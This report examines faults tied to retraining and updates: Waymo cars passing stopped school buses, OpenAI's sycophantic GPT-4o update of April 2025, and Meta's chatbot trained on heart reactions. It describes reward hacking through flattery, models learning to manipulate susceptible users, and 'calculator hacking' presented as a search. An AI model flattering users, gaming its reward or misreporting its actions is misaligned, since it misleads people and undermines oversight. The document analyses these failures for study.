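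An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence of a remaining problem, because every car had the update by then. The district said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*.

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The transport director told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo may have used the recordings for training, but the article does not say so.

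A session like this can show whether a car recognises different kinds of bus, but it is less useful for measuring how often the car fails. A car that wrongly passes one bus in 100 would still have about a 60% chance of completing 50 trials without a mistake. A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic that might make the software calculate that the car is in someone's way.

The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to Ekbatani. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 when a second federal investigation opened on 23 January. By the higher figure, the count rose by five in the two months after the update. Allowing for holidays, that is about 0.8 violations per school week, compared with 1.5 before. The update may have roughly halved the rate, but with so few events the difference could be due to chance. Waymo may also have changed how much it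 drove near schools.

### Better than human drivers

Waymo claimed in December that its mid-November updates had improved performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. The company's Safety Board had looked at how often people improperly pass school buses before deciding on the recall.

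According to Ekbatani, the district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it installed the cameras. School Bus Fleet notes that the vast majority involve human drivers.

Comparing the two requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. If the school year has 36 weeks, 7,000 passes a year is about 194 a week, and Waymo's 0.8 a week is about 0.4% of that. Waymo's cars would therefore have done better than average if they accounted for more than 0.4% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. They may well have, because robotaxis spend much of the day on the road, but these figures are not enough to tell. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for the missing number, a count of every vehicle's encounters with stopped school buses.

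Even if the claim is true, an average human driver is a low standard. Drivers who pass a school bus may be distracted or may not know the law, and a fine can change what they do next time. A fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it and will recur until engineers change the software. Sharing the same software also makes the fault easier to fix across the fleet, provided the engineers have identified the right cause.

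### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented incident after the update happened in Austin on 12 January 2026 and involved a person's mistake as well as the software. Waymo employs remote assistants who can send a car information or advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has published a preliminary account of the incident.

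NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that stopped on East Oltorf Street shortly before 8 a.m. with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while children were boarding. The car behind followed it, but there was no crash.

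This incident looks different from the defect in the recall report. The car had stopped, and the NTSB does not mention the software calculating that it was blocking anyone. The car drove on after receiving false information from the assistant. The software may have asked the assistant because it could not recognise the signals with enough confidence, or because Waymo designed it to ask in such situations. Why the assistant answered as they did is also unclear. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its investigation also covers similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route.

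If the signals were hard to recognise, Waymo could collect more recordings of school buses and retrain the perception software. That would reduce the number of questions, but the assistants could still answer the rest wrongly. The company could also change the rule so that a car stays where it is when its own sensors suggest a stop arm is out, whatever the assistant answers, but some cars would then get stuck behind parked buses.

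Answers from remote assistants would also be risky as training data. If a company used them as labels, the "No" in Austin would teach the model that a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms had no active signals. Waymo has not said it uses the answers this way. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked about the assistants' role and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

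### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that NHTSA will try to find out what caused the incidents that occurred after the remedy.

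Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned article based on NHTSA's opening document, quotes the agency as identifying "a large number of reported incidents". Most of those from the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, but the document lists eight citations from the Austin district. That is fewer than the number of violations the district counted, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

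Without dates, it is hard to interpret a finding that the majority of incidents came after the hotfix. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. At ten incidents a week, that period would have produced 90. If NHTSA then counted incidents for almost a year, or about 35 school weeks, three a week would add up to 105. The majority would then have come after the hotfix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%.

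The later incidents outnumber the earlier 90, and if nearly all of them happened before March, the fix would look much less effective. Only about 12 school weeks fell between 17 November and the beginning of March, so the cars would have had to pass more than seven buses a week, and the rate would have fallen by a quarter at most. Fleet growth could partly explain why the rate stayed that high, because more cars meet more buses.

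Waymo's reply makes the second possibility plausible. The company said that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The November update may have left much of the problem in place, and later changes may have fixed it. Those changes would have made children in Austin safer, but they would not show that the recall remedy was adequate.

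Citations are also an incomplete measure, because police and school districts can issue them only for violations they know about. Waymo's first known event led to no citation, and schools were closed for part of the period. Still, Austin's buses have cameras and the district had good reason to look for violations, so several months without a citation there would be meaningful evidence of improvement.

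| Incidents after the update | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025, Austin | The bus's lights had flashed for nearly a minute before the car passed | Why the car passed |
| 12 January 2026, Austin | The car stopped, and a remote assistant wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals | Why the software asked, why the assistant was wrong, and the probable cause |
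| 14 January 2026, Austin | The bus was on a special-needs route | Why the car passed |
| All incidents in NHTSA's first investigation | Most came after 17 November 2025 | The total, the number of encounters with buses, and how many incidents share the recalled defect |

Judging the fix depends on knowing what caused the later incidents. If the older feature still moves cars on while a stop arm is out, the hotfix did not do what Waymo described in the recall report. If the incidents came from poor recognition of signals or wrong answers by remote assistants, the hotfix may have fixed the defect it addressed, while the recall covered only part of a larger problem. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the exact software version in each incident, which should help distinguish these possibilities.

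NHTSA can open a recall query without finding that the fix failed. It could close the query without further action or press Waymo for a new or wider recall. Waymo has said it will answer the agency's questions. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026), the company also wants to continue discussing how recall procedures should apply to driverless software that changes over time.

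## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the thumbs-up reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Unlike Tesla and Waymo, which did not attribute their recalls to retraining, OpenAI believes that training on users' ratings probably helped make its model sycophantic, or too eager to please. In this case, a retraining loop very likely contributed to a fault in a released product.

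### What the companies may train on

ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn this off with a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Even when the setting is off, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work. The company says this helps it guard against misuse. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that opting out covers only new conversations, and that OpenAI does not train on business accounts' data unless the customer opts in.

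Google may train its models on Gemini chats while a setting called "Keep Activity" is on. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers also read some chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Even when the setting is off, Google may still use chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company will train on people's chats with its model Claude if "you choose to allow us", which sounds like an opt-in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that terms in force from September 2025 allow training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions can be accurate if users are given a choice with sharing already switched on.

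In September 2026, during a dispute over credit for a biological discovery, Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* This later statement is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which permits such training. Anthropic may have meant one particular model or one kind of account. If it meant every Claude model, it has not been using that permission.

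The retention periods for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Available for training unless the user opts out | Available for training while "Keep Activity" is on | Available for training unless the user disables the setting |
| How long the company keeps them | In the user's history until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed them | Up to five years, without the user's identity, if the user allows training |
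| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; kept for up to 30 days | No training; kept for 72 hours | No training |
| What a thumbs rating releases for training | The whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | The rating and up to 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep Activity" off | The whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years |

At all three companies, therefore, giving a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can put it in the training data even if the user has opted out. Anthropic applies the same exception to business customers. Rated conversations are almost the only ones from opted-out users that can reach the training data, so ratings influence which conversations a model learns from as well as how it scores them.

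### From release to rollback

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose between them. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them with some users. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

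OpenAI began releasing HH to everyone on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that HH validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

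By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the company published a first explanation on the night of 29 April. It published a longer one on 2 May. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the fault reached a very large number of people even though it lasted only four days.

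### How the ratings changed the reward

The weights OpenAI gives its reward signals matter most when different replies score highest on different signals. Suppose someone plans to put their savings into a café. ChatGPT could reply that the rent is higher than the likely takings, or that the plan is brilliant. The candid reply scores higher on the primary signal, which measures whether replies meet OpenAI's standards, but the flattering one scores higher on the ratings signal, which estimates how likely a user is to press thumbs-up.

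| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ratings signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total reward if ratings have 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total reward if ratings have 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Total reward if ratings have 50% of the weight | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The primary signal's scores are the same in every row and always higher for the candid reply, but by the last row its weight is too small to decide the outcome. OpenAI similarly believes that the changes in the April update, taken together, weakened the influence of a primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Even a small advantage for flattery can matter, because training repeats the comparison over many prompts and adjusts the model a little each time.

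The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can combine badly. If one change cuts the primary signal's weight from 80% to 68%, the candid reply still wins. A second change of the same size would also be safe on its own. Together, they cut the weight to 56%, and the flattering reply wins narrowly.

OpenAI's normal procedure makes this possible. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate the result. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but had no specific measure of sycophancy, the problem that emerged.

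There is little evidence that memory or fresher data contributed to the update's sycophancy. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory could plausibly have this effect, since a model that knows a user's opinions can agree with them more precisely. OpenAI has not explained how fresher data might have contributed. If the data included recent ChatGPT conversations, the model could have learned flattery from its predecessor's replies, but the data may have been just newer text from the web.

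There is stronger evidence that user ratings contributed to ChatGPT's shift towards agreeable replies. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour such replies and had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams who examined the updated model found that its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the ratings signal and compare the two versions. OpenAI has published no such comparison, though Meta AI has measured the effect of giving weight to a reward based on heart reactions.

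OpenAI's two explanations also differ on whether training on user ratings was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback this time. Three days later, OpenAI described the ratings as an "additional reward signal" that the update had introduced. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings less directly, such as to choose training examples. If so, earlier versions may already have learned some flattery from the ratings.

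### Why the release checks did not stop it

One way to judge a check is to ask whether its result would get worse if the fault were present. Only one of OpenAI's four main checks clearly passes this test.

| Check | What it measured | Likely effect of more flattery on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | None on mathematics and coding, uncertain on the rest |
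| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model helps malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Little, in most cases |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Better |
| Conversations with expert staff | Whether the model's behaviour seems right | Worse |

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured whether models followed that rule. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so a test was feasible. Even a poor result might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI used its evaluations of two other kinds of misbehaviour, deception and hallucination, more to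 track progress than to block launches.

The A/B test was misleading because it counted flattery as an improvement. In the café example, 90% of users would approve of the flattering reply and 50% of the candid one. A model trained to raise approval would learn to flatter, and it would then score higher than the old model in an A/B test that measures approval. Testing it on more people would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new model was better.

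An A/B test can still catch some failures of the reward. If OpenAI used a reward model to predict ratings, the chatbot might have learned to give replies that the reward model scored highly but real users disliked, and the A/B test would have exposed the difference. But the test cannot expose a fault in the ratings themselves. Counting how often people return doesn't help much either, since someone who enjoys flattery may well come back. Waymo runs a comparable risk because it builds its driver and the systems that test it on the same foundation model.

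OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but then OpenAI had a more specific warning than its explanation suggests.

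OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good scores and satisfied users and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". Testers often dislike a change in tone for reasons that have little to do with safety, and a company that stopped every release over a vague objection would rarely ship anything. These objections deserved more weight because they came from the only check that did not depend on user approval or on prompts written for other problems.

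Users liked HH in the test but objected within days of its release. Most of them may have gone on liking it. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, whereas people who posted complaints could compare many replies, see that ChatGPT praised everyone, and explain what bothered them. OpenAI's aggregate figures didn't capture that kind of information.

### Going back to a version with the same fault

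OpenAI said the restored model gave more balanced replies. This model was a late-March version that staff called GG, and it was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had already described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which documents the safety tests of a later model, supports this account. It reports that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service.

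A rollback removes only the faults introduced by the latest version. If each round of retraining makes a model slightly more flattering, the previous version is less flattering but may still be too flattering. OpenAI would need to compare several past versions on the same test to find out when the trend began, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, was in use for only a few days, but the reporters describe harm that continued through the spring and summer, so the cases do not show what HH in particular caused. They also cannot show how often a chatbot was a decisive factor, because many factors contribute to such a crisis.

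### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, try some models on volunteers before launch and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

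With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal to reduce sycophancy. It generated replies to conversations that resembled real use, scored each reply for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o had scored 0.145, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, based on a random sample of replies, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

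These are large improvements, and the sample from real conversations is better evidence than the fixed set. However, OpenAI used a sycophancy score both to train the models and to report the results. If the same grader produced both scores, training would not have penalized any subtle kind of flattery that the grader missed, and the reported results would not have counted it. The baseline was the version of GPT-4o then in service, so the figures do not show how HH would have scored. OpenAI also published no threshold above which it would have held GPT-5 back.

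According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found the newer model better at detecting mental health issues but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That month OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about a further update, for which it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had become 65–80% less common.

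By 2026 OpenAI had begun testing whole conversations. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), simulated users talk to the model at length about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and graders assess every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI also reviewed safety during its online experiments, where it no longer looked only at user approval. The offline tests had shown slightly worse results on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the online review found no increase in bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, which OpenAI introduced after a security incident, not because of flattery.

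A method from June 2026 comes closest to the independent check that was missing in 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies, so the check doesn't rely on thumbs-up ratings from users. The method works for any behaviour that a grader can recognise. It can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, but flattery on the scale of April 2025 would have been far more common than that.

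In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For 13 types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, were right in 7. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not reliably beat the assumption that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

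The method's main weakness for detecting sycophancy is that it replaces only one reply. The user's earlier messages were reactions to the old model, so the test would miss flattery that builds up as a person and a chatbot encourage each other. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but they tested this only for the behaviours they tracked. The method also depends on the grader, itself an OpenAI model, to detect flattery.

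### Whether to reward approval at all

Critics object to using approval as a reward, as well as to the weight OpenAI gave to ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that replies look better without being better. This is reward hacking, and on this view any reward based on approval encourages it. In simulations, models trained on users' approval have learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to influence. A smaller weight would reduce the incentive without removing it, and the safe weight could change whenever OpenAI adjusted another part of training.

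OpenAI's proposed remedy, long-term satisfaction, is hard to measure, and the obvious substitute is whether people keep coming back. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but the result is still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

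The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality, which accommodates different tastes but also makes it easier for someone who wants constant agreement to get it.

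There is still a good case for collecting ratings. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People are the best judges of some things, such as whether a joke was funny or an explanation was too long. A company that ignored their reactions would have to rely on its staff to judge what suits hundreds of millions of people. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix for models that are too eager to please.

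Companies can use ratings to choose which conversations to review without using them as the reward. A thumbs-down would then save a conversation for someone else to judge. Google's reviewers already do something similar when they read chats and suggest better replies. OpenAI used feedback this way when it tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Reviewers cost far more than ratings and may also prefer agreeable answers, but they can check whether a reply is true before a model learns from it.

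## Meta AI's training on heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published a comparison of models trained with and without a signal from users. The signal was the heart that users can put on a reply from its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They tested the versions on Meta AI's users and measured each version's gain in hearts and loss in helpfulness and safety.

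### Why Meta chose hearts

Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a reply and picking the emoji. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but Meta has enough traffic to collect many, and their meaning is plainly positive. Han and colleagues also wanted a signal that correlated with long-term satisfaction. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week, controlling for how much they used the chatbot that first day. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

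These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause people to return, a model that got more hearts would have little effect, because an increase of 10 percentage points is 100 times the average heart rate. The largest increase in Meta's live test was from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the regression measured hearts as a share of replies, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

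### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. A million ordinary messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%, or 100,000 of a million examples.

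The other 900,000 replies counted as negative examples, though most of their recipients probably just didn't react. Given a reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scores the first higher 85% of the time. It is poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

The score predicted heart reactions well. Han and colleagues scored ten candidate versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions found in A/B tests. They suggest using the score, together with other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

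However, Meta had not trained those ten versions to raise the score. A forecast that is accurate for ordinary models can fail for one that has learned to exploit it. In the two versions that Meta did train on the score, the score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The score ranked the two versions correctly but rose more than hearts did in both.

### What more hearts cost

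The training combined the heart model with two other reward models, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues adapted a method for training one model on several goals, which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) described in *The Perfect Blend*. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. One run took one to two days on 256 GPUs.

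| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies in the live test | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
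| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The weights in the last two columns add up to more than 1, so safety's share of the total falls from 30% to 27% and then to 23%, although its weight stays the same. In the aggressive version, hearts have the same weight as safety.

The 28% gain in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

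Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, and the difference between two replies' scores corresponds to the probability that annotators would prefer one to the other. If Meta reported the scores on their original scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would choose the baseline's reply over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

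The safety result is harder to judge. Violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further. Perhaps even a small weight causes most of the increase, or perhaps the difference is partly noise. The paper gives no margins of error or number of prompts for this test. Its introduction says that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but that description is too favorable, especially for the aggressive version.

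### Affectionate sign-offs

The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. It did this most when a prompt was unclear or contained no instruction. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot wished them well and said "bye". Han and colleagues also show a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting that says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

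People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user was probably thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model's training data attaches the heart to the last reply. The model can't easily distinguish whether the farewell prompted the heart or just came when people tend to leave one.

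Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This could matter more than the odd farewell. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline asked what was wrong. The reply with the higher heart score asked whether the user wanted to talk, but then said that tough times are temporary and listed resources.

The farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. "Bye" appeared in 2.1 percentage points more replies in the aggressive version than in the baseline. If each of those replies was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart, they would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Filtering out every unnecessary "bye" would therefore leave most of the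 change.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, because they saw no repeated farewells in the moderate version's replies. Yet the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions. The researchers found the farewells by reading replies, a method they acknowledge is too slow and coarse to catch subtler changes. Users' behaviour determines what the heart signal rewards, so nobody at Meta can list all of it in advance.

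### The penalty on refusals

The heart model also gave low scores to some correct refusals. People who ask for help with something dangerous rarely thank the chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that people also dislike being refused when their request is harmless, so the model would still learn from the remaining data that refusals get few hearts. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

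Other evidence suggests that users' votes have the same problem as hearts. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal replies and 16% for refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data. Voters were more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the person had asked.

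Using continued conversation as a reward can produce the same bias. A chatbot may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this inconsistency to compare what users did after refusals and after answers in logs from 15 models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. A user giving up after a proper refusal may be the right outcome, but a reward for continued conversation would count it as a failure.

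Safety in Meta's experiment therefore depended on the safety reward being strong enough. In an invented example, someone asks for a plan to eat nothing for ten days before a wedding. A cautious reply declines, explains the danger and suggests a milder diet, while an encouraging reply supplies the plan and cheers the person on. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are also invented, but the weights are Meta's.

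| | Cautious reply | Encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Safety score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Heart score | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total with baseline weights | 0.690 | 0.635 |
| Total with moderate weights | 0.710 | 0.695 |
| Total with aggressive weights | 0.750 | 0.815 |

The encouraging reply's total with the aggressive weights is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.815. It wins despite its much lower safety score because its lead in hearts outweighs the difference. With these scores, the encouraging reply wins once the weight on hearts exceeds about 0.14. Engineers could not know that threshold in advance, and it would be different for another request.

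The example simplifies Meta's method, in which each reward model scored replies only to its own set of prompts. This separation could make the real method less safe than the example in one respect. The heart reward model's prompts came from ordinary use of the chatbot. If one of them was a dangerous request, the choice among the four replies depended only on that model's scores, which were biased against refusals. The safety reward model scored replies to a separate set of adversarial prompts, so the chatbot had to apply what it learned from those to dangerous requests in ordinary use.

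A minimum safety score would give more protection than a weight on safety. If engineers rejected every reply with a safety score below 0.8, they would reject the encouraging reply however many hearts it was likely to earn. Xu and colleagues had criticised the usual practice of tuning weights by intuition and proposed training under constraints instead. Han and colleagues added the rewards together and tried different weights, but they suggest a constraint for future work. Under that constraint, the model would earn credit for hearts only when its helpfulness score was high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation and discourage one at the start. A minimum safety score would still work only if the reward model gave dangerous replies low scores.

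### From one round to many

Han and colleagues tested only one round of retraining. They did not train a new reward model on the hearts that users gave the aggressive version. A second round could have corrected the farewells if users had grown tired of them and stopped leaving hearts. It could also have made them worse, since the new data would have contained about four times as many farewells. The paper also does not report whether users of the two new versions were more likely to return, or whether those versions flattered people more.

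Researchers at Meta have since tried a more informative signal, the messages people write after a disappointing reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of their messages, users retried a request and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail. The researchers had a small model rewrite the disappointing replies using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites.

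Without quality filtering, the gain on a test that simulated users' judgements was 2.5 percentage points. Using reward models to filter out poor examples raised it to 23.4 points, because some feedback was harmful or contradicted the original request. Written feedback at least indicates what was wrong, but it too needed an independent check. The experiment used fixed data, and Jin and colleagues only predict that a live loop would do better.

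Meta has published results from a live retraining loop for a different product, the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The aim was to increase engagement. In week-long A/B tests, the best versions raised the number of people using the characters by 8.8% and how much they used them by 19.4%.

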